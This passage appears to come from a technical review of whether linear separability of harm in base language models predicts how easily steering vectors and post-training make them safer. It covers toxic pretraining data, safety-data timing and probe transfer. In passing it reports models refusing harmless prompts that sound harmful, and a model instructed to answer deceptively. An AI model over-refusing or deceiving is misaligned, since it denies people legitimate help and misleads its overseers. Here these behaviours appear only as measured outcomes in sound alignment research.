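In the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance alone predicts much of the slope, as we would expect if dose mattered. In the Llama models, the distance predicts almost none of the slope unless it is divided by the spread. Using a vector of the same length for every dataset would show how much of the correlation remains when the dose is the same.

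The link that Braun and colleagues found between d′ and steerability is further evidence, since d′ also accounts for spread. Datasets with a higher d′ also had fewer questions where steering moved the answer the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found a similar pattern when measuring d′ along a logistic probe and along the Fisher discriminant. Both directions fully separated the answers even for a poorly steerable dataset, but this is nearly guaranteed because they were fitted and scored on the same 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions. The difference in means is less prone to this problem, so it is the better choice for such a comparison.

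Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to writing like Marie Curie. They found no relation between how well separated a behaviour's examples were and how strongly the steered text showed the behaviour (correlation −0.045). With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which is consistent with a weak correlation but not with one of 0.76.

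Bas and Novak didn't divide their measure of separation by the spread, which could be part of the explanation. In the table above, the undivided distance also had a correlation near zero in Llama 3.1 8B, but its rank correlation there was 0.49, compared with −0.12 for Bas and Novak. The table pools layers, and vectors tend to be longer in deeper layers, which could weaken a linear correlation more than a rank correlation. Bas and Novak avoided this problem by using a single layer. They also describe their measure inconsistently, once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between trait ratings. If it was the second, their result isn't evidence about separation in activation space.

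The choice of outcome measure probably matters more. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 rate how much of the trait the steered text showed, and used the average rating instead of the change from unsteered text. If steering raises one trait from 10 to 50 and another from 85 to 90, the second has the higher final rating even though steering changed it far less. Their ratings also rose with steering strength at first, then fell as the text became incoherent. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 across all steered text, compared with about 88 for a model prompted to show the trait. A logit difference between two fixed answers can keep rising at strengths that would make freely generated text incoherent, and Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test fluency.

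The two studies therefore differ in their predictor, their outcome and probably their dose, and nobody seems to have varied these one at a time. There is good evidence for a relation in multiple-choice preferences, but it is still unclear whether one holds for free text, which matters most in a base model.

Bas and Novak also found that larger training sets produced smaller raw differences between the classes but better steering. Estimation noise would have this effect. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds, the difference estimated from 50 examples per class has a length of 13.4 and a cosine of 0.30 with the true direction. With 225 examples per class, the length falls to 7.2 and the cosine rises to 0.55. A long difference in means can therefore indicate too little data. Better separation also makes the estimated vector more accurate, as in the synthetic experiment of Bhattarai and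 Alhanai, which may be why separation predicts steerability.

The alignment hypothesis predicts that a base model with better separation is easier to steer away from the same harm, but none of these correlations compares models. Billa comes closest to testing this, using five Pythia base models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa counted a concept as aligned with the output if the model's final readout, applied to a middle or late layer, already gave the right next word. This alignment roughly doubled from the smallest model to the largest, and the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, but model size could explain both changes. Billa also found that a concept's score in a Gemma model predicted its steerability in a Llama model nearly as well as the Llama model's own score did. The score may therefore depend more on the concept than on the model, which would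 make it a poor basis for ranking base models.

### Why the most separable layer can be a poor place to steer

If separation predicted steering well enough, a researcher could choose the steering layer from the activations alone. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TOPOSTEER* on six persona datasets in five instruction-tuned models. They ranked the layers by a Fisher-type ratio, which divides the separation along the steering vector by the spread. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the persona.

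| Model | Unsteered | One random layer | Most separable layer | Three random layers | Three most separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.4 | 77.0 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 85.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 81.9 |

Steering at the most separable layer worked better than steering at a random one in only two of the five models, and the same was true when steering at three layers. In Qwen-3B, steering at the most separable layer was worse than not steering. Dividing separation by the spread therefore doesn't make it a reliable way to choose a layer.

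This is compatible with the partial correlation of 0.74 that Bhattarai and Alhanai found after removing dataset averages. A correlation over all layers can be high because early layers separate the classes poorly and steering at them has little effect. Choosing the best layer requires ranking the good layers correctly, which is hard because many of them separate the classes about equally well.

Steering also requires that the later layers can turn the added vector into the intended words. Billa tested this in Gemma-2-2B on simple completions, such as the next day of the week or the opposite of "hot". At layer 15 of 26, a nonlinear probe recovered the right word more than 70% of the time for every type of completion, but the model's own readout recovered none and steering had no effect. Both the readout and steering began to work at layer 22 and later. In five models, the readout's best accuracy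 had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect across 24 concepts with two possible answers each.

The readout is one particular linear map and another might have worked, so Billa's conclusion that the model encodes these concepts nonlinearly in its middle layers doesn't follow. The high correlation is also less surprising than it looks, because a vector added near the last layer reaches the output almost unchanged, so the readout nearly measures the steering effect itself. Harm has no single right next word, so a harm test would need a set of words. Still, the results show that a concept can be easy to read at a layer where adding its vector does nothing.

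### Why the best-separating direction can steer badly

Even at one layer, the direction that separates two classes best need not be the best one to add. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found this when they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of conflict between the system prompt and the user, such as a demand for JSON against a demand for plain text. The share of genuine answers that followed the system prompt was:

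| Vector added at layer 12 | Compliance with the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Fisher discriminant, which separated the outcomes best | 0.156 |
| A logistic probe for one kind of conflict (strength 5) | 0.11–0.26 |
| Average of the four logistic probes (strength 5) | 0.395 |
| Average of the four logistic probes (strength 7) | 0.530 |

On the full set of 41 conflicts, the Fisher discriminant predicted the outcome with 97% balanced accuracy at its best layer. A classifier that used only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the prompts reached 80%. The activations therefore added a good deal of predictive information, but that information wasn't useful for steering in this form.

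The way the Fisher discriminant is calculated suggests why. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the class means differ by (2, 1), the standard deviations within each class are 2 and 0.5, and the discriminant is (0.5, 4). Adding the difference in means moves a harmless activation by one standard deviation on the first coordinate and two on the second, to where harmful activations usually lie. Adding a vector of the same length along the discriminant moves it by 0.14 and 4.4 standard deviations, which barely changes the first coordinate and pushes the second far past the harmful mean. The discriminant separates the classes well because it gives little weight to the noisy first coordinate, but the model may rely on that coordinate.

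Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain difference in means, which is the standard choice, so their experiment doesn't show how well it would have worked. Two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction never responded to the average of the probes either. The experiment covered only one model and instructions about format and style, but it shows that held-out accuracy alone is not enough to choose which vector to add.

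Shafran and Geva explain such failures with a formula. Let r be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the logits. Adding a small vector v changes the total probability of the concept's words by approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation run over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The factor σ(Jv) measures how much v changes the output at all. If the concept's words have a total probability P, then σ(r) = √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.03 for P = 0.1% and 0.46 for P = 30%. The correlation measures whether v favours the concept's words over others.

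Because the factors multiply, one low value is enough to weaken or reverse the effect. In 16,000 ordinary texts, a low σ(Jv) cut the effect by 84% and a low σ(r) by 95%, and a low correlation could make the vector suppress its own concept. The output was also sensitive to very few directions, equivalent to about 1% of the residual stream's width. A probe can put most of its weight on the other directions and still classify well.

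Shafran and Geva therefore trained "causal probes". For each concept and layer, they restricted the probe to the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive on average across their example texts. Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The steering score, which combines the ratings for concept and fluency, rose by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma.

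The restricted probe was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one, so the concept was present in directions that affect the output. The ordinary probe steered badly because nothing in its training favoured those directions. The practical gain is smaller than it looks from the percentages, since causal probes often did no better than the difference in means, which requires no training. For harm in a base model, it is sensible to report separability with a trained probe and to steer with the difference in means.

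### What effects and null results establish

If a vector changes the output as intended, and random vectors of the same length do not, then moving the activations along it influences what the model writes. A probe score can't establish this influence. Even so, the model may not normally use this direction. For example, a toxicity vector might only raise the logits of swear words, without affecting whatever normally makes the base model write abuse.

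Successful steering also doesn't show that a vector is the only direction for a behaviour. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The cosine similarity between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they steered about equally well on average. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can thus have similar effects.

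Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* did this with components of a true/false probe in a model that had been told to answer deceptively. It removed 16 components that both the probe and the model's output depended on, which changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The text stayed coherent, and nearly all the changes went the same way, which shows that the components influence the output. But the answers became no more accurate, so the components affected how readily the model said "True" rather than how honest it was. A harm vector needs the same check, because text can contain fewer toxic words without being less harmful.

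Null results are harder to interpret, as *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) illustrates. People take different risks after a loss depending on whether it is still on paper or has been settled. Walsh and Barkett found a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B that separates the two situations, including in prompts written by another model. They then steered with it while the model chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they added or subtracted the vector, which looks more like a general disturbance than control over the model's risk-taking.

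Walsh and Barkett conclude that the model can represent the distinction without basing its bets on it. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the vector may have been too weak to have much effect. When they asked the model directly whether an outcome was settled, a similar vector raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%. If steering hardly changes the model's answers about the distinction, it can't show whether the distinction affects bets. More than a quarter of the 648 prompts also dropped out of the comparison because steered or unsteered answers had the wrong format.

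A null result could also come from steering at the wrong layer. If Billa had stopped at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, no type of completion would have seemed steerable. The vector could also be added at the wrong place in the text, or the model could carry the same information in other directions or recompute it later. In a base model, the openings might almost never lead to harmful text, so steering would have nothing to suppress. A researcher should try several layers and strengths before treating a null result as evidence that a base model doesn't use its harm direction. They should also first show that the same vector can change something closely tied to harm, such as whether the model completes "This comment is" with "abusive" or "friendly".

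## Comparing base models and their post-trained successors

The alignment hypothesis is about whole base models, not datasets or layers within one model. To test it, a researcher has to measure separability in two base models under the same conditions, give both the same post-training, and compare how much each improves and what each loses in the process.

### What to hold equal

| Factor | How it distorts the comparison | What to do if it differs |
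|---|---|---|
| Prompts, labels and splits | An easier dataset raises any model's score | Rescore both models on one dataset; don't compare published scores |
| Tokeniser | The last 8 tokens cover different amounts of text | Average over the same words, or over the whole prompt |
| Width | Changes the estimation noise, the probe's capacity and the trace-based ratio | Reduce both models to the same number of dimensions |
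| Scale of activations | Changes raw margins and steering doses | Standardise each model separately; match steering by its cost in loss |
| Pretraining seed | Two runs on the same data differ by chance | Train several runs, or limit the claim to the two checkpoints |
| Amount of pretraining text | More text can improve every representation | Also compare checkpoints with equal numbers of tokens |
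| Instruction or safety data in pretraining | The base model may already have learned to refuse | Use an earlier checkpoint, and report the mixture |

A model's width can raise or lower its score. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, trained probes to tell positive from negative emotional situations in models of several families and sizes. On emotions left out of training, the probes were clearly more accurate in models with more than 2,000 dimensions than in narrower ones. The wider models also had more parameters and different training data, so width may not be the cause. The result also may not hold for harmful content.

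Estimation noise lowers AUROC more in the wider model. In the earlier example of two round clouds, with a true d′ of 4 and 225 prompts per class, the difference in means would have an AUROC on new prompts of about 0.949 with 3,584 dimensions and 0.925 with 5,120. The effect would usually be smaller with real activations.

One remedy is to project both models' activations onto the same number of principal components, fitted on the training prompts. This can discard the harm direction if harm accounts for little of the variance, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison with, say, 50, 100 and 200 components. If the ranking of the models changes, the comparison depends too much on dimension to support a conclusion.

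Variation between training seeds is harder to account for, because a released base model usually comes from a single pretraining run, and adding test prompts can't show how much a second run would have differed. It is also hard to check whether the pretraining data included instruction data, because many developers don't publish their mixtures. A researcher can at least give the base model bare questions and see whether it answers like an assistant.

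### Olmo-1B with and without toxic forum posts

Li and colleagues avoided most of these problems by pretraining their own models. They mixed C4, a filtered web corpus, with posts from the forum 4chan, varying 4chan's share of the mixture from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Every model used the Olmo-1B architecture, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and they trained two models on each mixture, using different seeds. They chose this design because a rare feature in the toy experiment became less entangled as its share of the data grew.

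The extra text could have improved the models generally. To check, Li and colleagues compared checkpoints trained on equal numbers of tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy rose only from 31.2% with no toxic data to 32.8% with 20% toxic data, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. This makes a large general benefit unlikely, though the check did not cover the probes.

The researchers compared a model trained without toxic data with one trained on 25% toxic data. In each model, they fitted one probe to the last-token output of each of the 384 attention heads, using four fifths of 8,960 ToxiGen texts for training and the rest for validation. Mean accuracy was higher in the second model, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The second model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters because their steering method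 changes only 30 heads.

To measure alignability, Li and colleagues sampled 3,000 openings each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to lead to toxic continuations. They used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. To measure side effects, they recorded how much next-token loss rose on ordinary web text.

| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
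|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Comparing the two models at the same nominal steering strength would be unfair. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the model trained with toxic data but by only 0.28 in the clean model, so it was effectively stronger in the first. It is better to compare results with similar loss. On ToxiGen, the model trained with toxic data had a toxicity of 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, less than half the clean model's 19.82 at a loss of 2.88.

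On RealToxicityPrompts, the same two rows show almost no advantage from toxic data. Toxicity was 14.28 with toxic data and 13.33 without, but interpolating the clean model's results to a loss of 2.85 gives about 14.7. With weak steering and at equal loss, toxicity was about 18 points lower on ToxiGen and 4 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts for the model with toxic data. The head probes were trained on ToxiGen. If the steering directions came from those probes, RealToxicityPrompts is the more independent test, and the benefit there is modest.

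Li and colleagues also tested methods that don't use the probes. When a prompt asked for respectful text, the model trained with 10% toxic data scored 29.07 on ToxiGen and 24.84 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 32.12 and 31.00 for the clean model, at the same loss. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs.

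| Toxic data | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

Toxic data changed the results of supervised fine-tuning by at most about two points. With DPO, it cut toxicity by 11 points on ToxiGen and by more than half on RealToxicityPrompts, while the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.73. This is the best evidence in the experiment that some toxic data makes a base model easier to align. The result holds on both sets of prompts and doesn't depend on the choice of steering direction.

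### Whether separability explains the Olmo-1B results

The experiment changed the pretraining data and found that both separability and alignability changed, but this doesn't show that the change in separability caused the change in alignability. A model trained on toxic forum posts may respond differently to prompts and preference pairs for reasons that have little to do with linear separation.

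The interval also understates the uncertainty in the probe result. The 384 heads are not independent observations, because all the heads in a model share one pretraining run and all the probes share the same validation texts. It is unclear what counted as an observation. If the interval came from a t-test on the individual heads, the p-value should be below 10⁻¹⁰, but the reported value is 0.0002. The interval and p-value together would fit a t-test on about six values.

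The pretraining run is the natural unit of analysis for a claim about pretraining data. With two runs per mixture, the standard error of the difference between mixtures equals the standard deviation between runs on the same mixture, and the difference must be at least 4.3 standard errors to be significant. The observed difference is about 0.93 points, so it would be significant only if that standard deviation were below about 0.2 points, and two seeds are too few to estimate it well.

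Li and colleagues also trained new probes on the residual stream and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens nearest to the toxicity direction. About 6 were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the model trained with 25% toxic data. Even if the tokens were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance almost a fifth of the time.

The biggest gap in the argument is between 10% and 25%, because the reported probe comparison covers only the two ends of the range. Steered toxicity was lowest at 10% and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. If separability also peaked at 10%, these results would fit the hypothesis well. But the models' ability to detect toxicity when asked directly kept improving up to 25%. If the probes followed the same pattern, separability kept rising above 10% while steerability fell.

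Probing all twelve models would test this with little compute. A stronger test would train many models on the same data mixture with different random seeds, then check whether those with better separation were also easier to align. Differences in the data could not explain the result, but the test would work only if the models varied enough from seed to seed.

### Removing a subject from the pretraining data

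If exposure to a concept makes a model easier to control, filtering that concept out of the training data should make the model harder to control. Rathi and Radford tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered medical content in three ways. Document filtering removed whole documents. Token removal replaced each medical token with a placeholder. Loss masking left the medical tokens visible but did not train the model to predict them.

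Filtering barely reduced how well linear probes could tell medical from non-medical tokens. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on an unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

The 1.8-billion-parameter models nevertheless responded very differently to refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained them as chat models, then taught them to refuse health questions while answering ordinary instructions, using three seeds for each model. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, but it did not refuse ordinary instructions notably more often. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model failed to learn the distinction and refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

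The two tasks differ, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Li and colleagues. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting tokens it was never trained on. Detecting toxicity is harder because the same words occur in toxic and harmless text. Rathi and Radford's follow-up probes support this explanation, since the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Both are medical topics, so a model can't separate them by whether the tokens are familiar.

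A similar problem could affect a harm probe. If developers have filtered dangerous topics from a base model's training data, a probe might separate harmful requests well just because their vocabulary is unfamiliar to the model. Testing the probe on pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same dangerous topic would reveal this, since the vocabulary of both would be equally unfamiliar.

### Adding safety data early or late

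In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured separability and safety in the same base models. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, beginning with only safe text. After 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, they added dialogues with refusals and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the risks. A fourth model never received these additions. In one version of the experiment, a special tag marked the harmful text as potentially unsafe.

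They then trained probes on the last layer to distinguish web texts that GPT-4o-mini had rated safe from those it had rated unsafe. Earlier additions gave slightly better separation without the tag and much better separation with it. The first and middle layers showed similar trends, with lower separability overall.

Under standard decoding, the model with the best separation was not the safest. Base models that received the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining produced fewer harmful completions than those that received it from the start, and the same held after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on maths problems, introducing the safety data at 20% of pretraining gave the best results.

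Separability did agree with safety under a decoding method that drops candidate continuations when the model gives the tag a high probability. With this method, starting from the beginning was best. But some of that agreement follows from how the two are measured. The last layer's activation determines the next-token probabilities, and these models had learned to predict the tag after harmful text. A last-layer probe could therefore score well by detecting the tag's probability, which the decoding method also uses.

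The comparison is confounded because starting earlier also means more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of data, so timing probably matters as well. Researchers comparing base models should check whether the pretraining data contained safety labels or tags, because a high probe score may then partly reflect what the developers taught the model to predict.

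### Using a base model's probe on its successors

A second kind of comparison is between a base model and its post-trained successors. They usually share an architecture, width and tokeniser, which removes many of the problems above. In the second half of the experiment in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos applied each base model's probe to the developer's instruction-tuned version and to a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1.

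The probe stayed exactly as it was, including its layer and the means and standard deviations from the base model. For comparison, Tsatsos also trained a new probe on each successor. The results on XSTest were:

| Base model and AUROC | Successor | Rotation | Base model's probe | Successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.878 | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
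| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.908 | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 0.899 | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 0.931 | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The base model's probe scored between 0.011 lower and 0.027 higher on the successors than on the base model. On OR-Bench, it scored between 0.015 lower and 0.053 higher. There is no sign that post-training destroys the separation a base model has learned, although the XSTest intervals do not rule out somewhat larger losses in the distilled models.

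Rotation is the angle between the difference-in-means directions of the base model and the successor, after dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. If the successor's activations form two round clouds, a direction that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of d′, whether the error comes from rotation or from estimation noise. A rotation of 35° should therefore reduce d′ by only about 18%.

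The distilled Llama model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. Multiplying by cos 35.1° = 0.82 gives a d′ of 1.71, or a predicted AUROC of 0.886. The transferred probe did slightly better, at 0.897. Across the four distilled models, transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the successor's d′, compared with the 82% to 86% that the angles predict. A probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector, so part of the rotation may have been in directions it ignores. In the instruction-tuned models, the share kept was above the prediction for two and below it for two.

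The rotation also does not show that distillation changed the representation of harm in particular. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from the same prompts using labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five used the different ways to split the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three used whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Under distillation, the harm direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group-split directions in three model families and slightly less in the fourth. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the harm direction in all four families.

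A probe reused as a filter on a successor model needs a new threshold, even if its AUROC is stable. With the threshold at zero, the base models' probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts in the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% in the base models.

### Harm and truth transfer better than refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a similar contrast between representations that post-training preserves and one it changes. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with two successors, one given only supervised fine-tuning and the other fully instruction-tuned. For true and false statements, probes from the base model were nearly as accurate on the successors as the successors' own probes, and sometimes more accurate. The differences ranged from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points across six datasets.

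The refusal direction transferred much less well. Du and colleagues computed it in each model as the difference in mean activations between AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of its successors. Adding its own direction made the instruction-tuned model refuse every harmless test prompt, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. But in the version with only supervised fine-tuning, adding the base model's direction raised refusals of harmless prompts to 85%. Removing the base model's direction barely reduced refusals of harmful prompts in either successor.

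The low cosine may partly come from the selection procedure. For each model, Du and colleagues searched all layers and token positions for the direction with the strongest effect on refusal. Two directions from different places in the network can have a low cosine even if post-training has changed little. But the failed steering test in the instruction-tuned model is a separate result, and it is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm and refusal are distinct. A researcher who wants to know whether a base model's harm score will hold after post-training should therefore test the harm label itself rather than infer the answer from refusal.

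### Scores before and after post-training

Harmful content was already separable in the base models, and post-training usually made it slightly more so. Probes trained on the successors scored higher than those trained on the base models in all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons on XSTest, by 0.003 to 0.052, and in six of the eight on OR-Bench. The exceptions were the two successors of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored slightly lower than their base model.

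The AUROCs in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* show a similar gain on a different set of prompts, from 0.907–0.944 in the base models to 0.946–0.976 in their aligned versions. A word-count classifier scored 0.834 to 0.846. The gain looks larger when the scores are converted to d′ and compared with word counts. The base models exceed the word-count classifier by about 0.4 to 0.9, and the aligned models by about 0.8 to 1.4. Pretraining therefore accounts for most of the total separation, but post-training may add a good deal to the part that word counts can't explain.

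One comparison seems to show the opposite. Sahoo and colleagues found toxic comments less separable in their instruction-tuned Qwen model than in the base model, and they attribute this to alignment. The instruction-tuned model had a lower silhouette (0.198), a lower Fisher ratio (3.12) and a higher class overlap (18.7%).

But the two models also differ in size, and the comparison used a single random seed. Computing the statistics on the training examples is probably a lesser problem, because with about 3,500 comments per class and the reported widths of 896 and 1,024, estimation noise would add only about 0.3 to each Fisher ratio. Comparing the 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model with its own base model would show whether alignment lowers separability for toxic text. Even if it does, alignment could still raise separability for harmful requests, which is a different label.

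### What near-equal scores imply for prediction

Post-training changes behaviour far more than it changes separability. Du and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful prompts and the instruction-tuned version refused 98%. Tsatsos's probes had AUROCs of 0.908 for the base model and 0.948 for the instruction-tuned model. This rise in separability is probably too small to explain the jump in refusals. More plausibly, the base model already encoded most of the information about whether a prompt was harmful, and post-training made the model use that information to refuse.

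Separability may therefore be a precondition for alignment, but if every capable base model meets it, it would not help predict which one will align best. A useful predictor has to vary between base models by more than its measurement error. Tsatsos's four AUROCs on XSTest have a standard deviation of 0.022. If the measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.015, about half of the observed variance would be noise, and a true correlation of 0.8 with alignability would appear as about 0.58. Detecting a correlation of 0.58 with 80% probability would take about 21 base models. With four models, only a correlation above 0.95 would be statistically significant.

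An experiment on behaviour shows that models with near-equal scores can also differ in ways that appear only later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining from one early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B in six branches. Each branch received 500 million tokens from a single source, equal to about 1% of the text the model had already seen. One branch received ordinary web text, and another received safety text with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals.

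After fine-tuning, the web and safety branches were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The same DPO training then lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch, averaged over three benchmarks and three seeds. In a separate test, reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered refusal by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch, although both learned the arithmetic equally well.

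Data order also mattered. Two branches received the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. The branch that received the safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points under DPO, compared with 35.9 for the branch that received it first. The difference between the web and safety branches shrank from 9.1 points for the early checkpoint to about 0.5 for one that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, where the extra text made up a smaller share of pretraining.

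Lu and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations, so their result doesn't show that separability would also have failed to reveal the difference. Probing the branches before fine-tuning would be a good test of whether separability is a useful measure. If the safety branch had a clearly higher harm score, separability would have predicted a difference that the usual benchmarks did not. If the scores were equal, it would have failed to predict an important difference in how the models respond to post-training.

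The outcome measure in such a test needs as much care as the score. The safety branch kept more of its refusals, but it also refused more harmless prompts that sound harmful, and a harm classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful its answers were. Counting only refusals of harmful requests would therefore overstate the branch's alignability.
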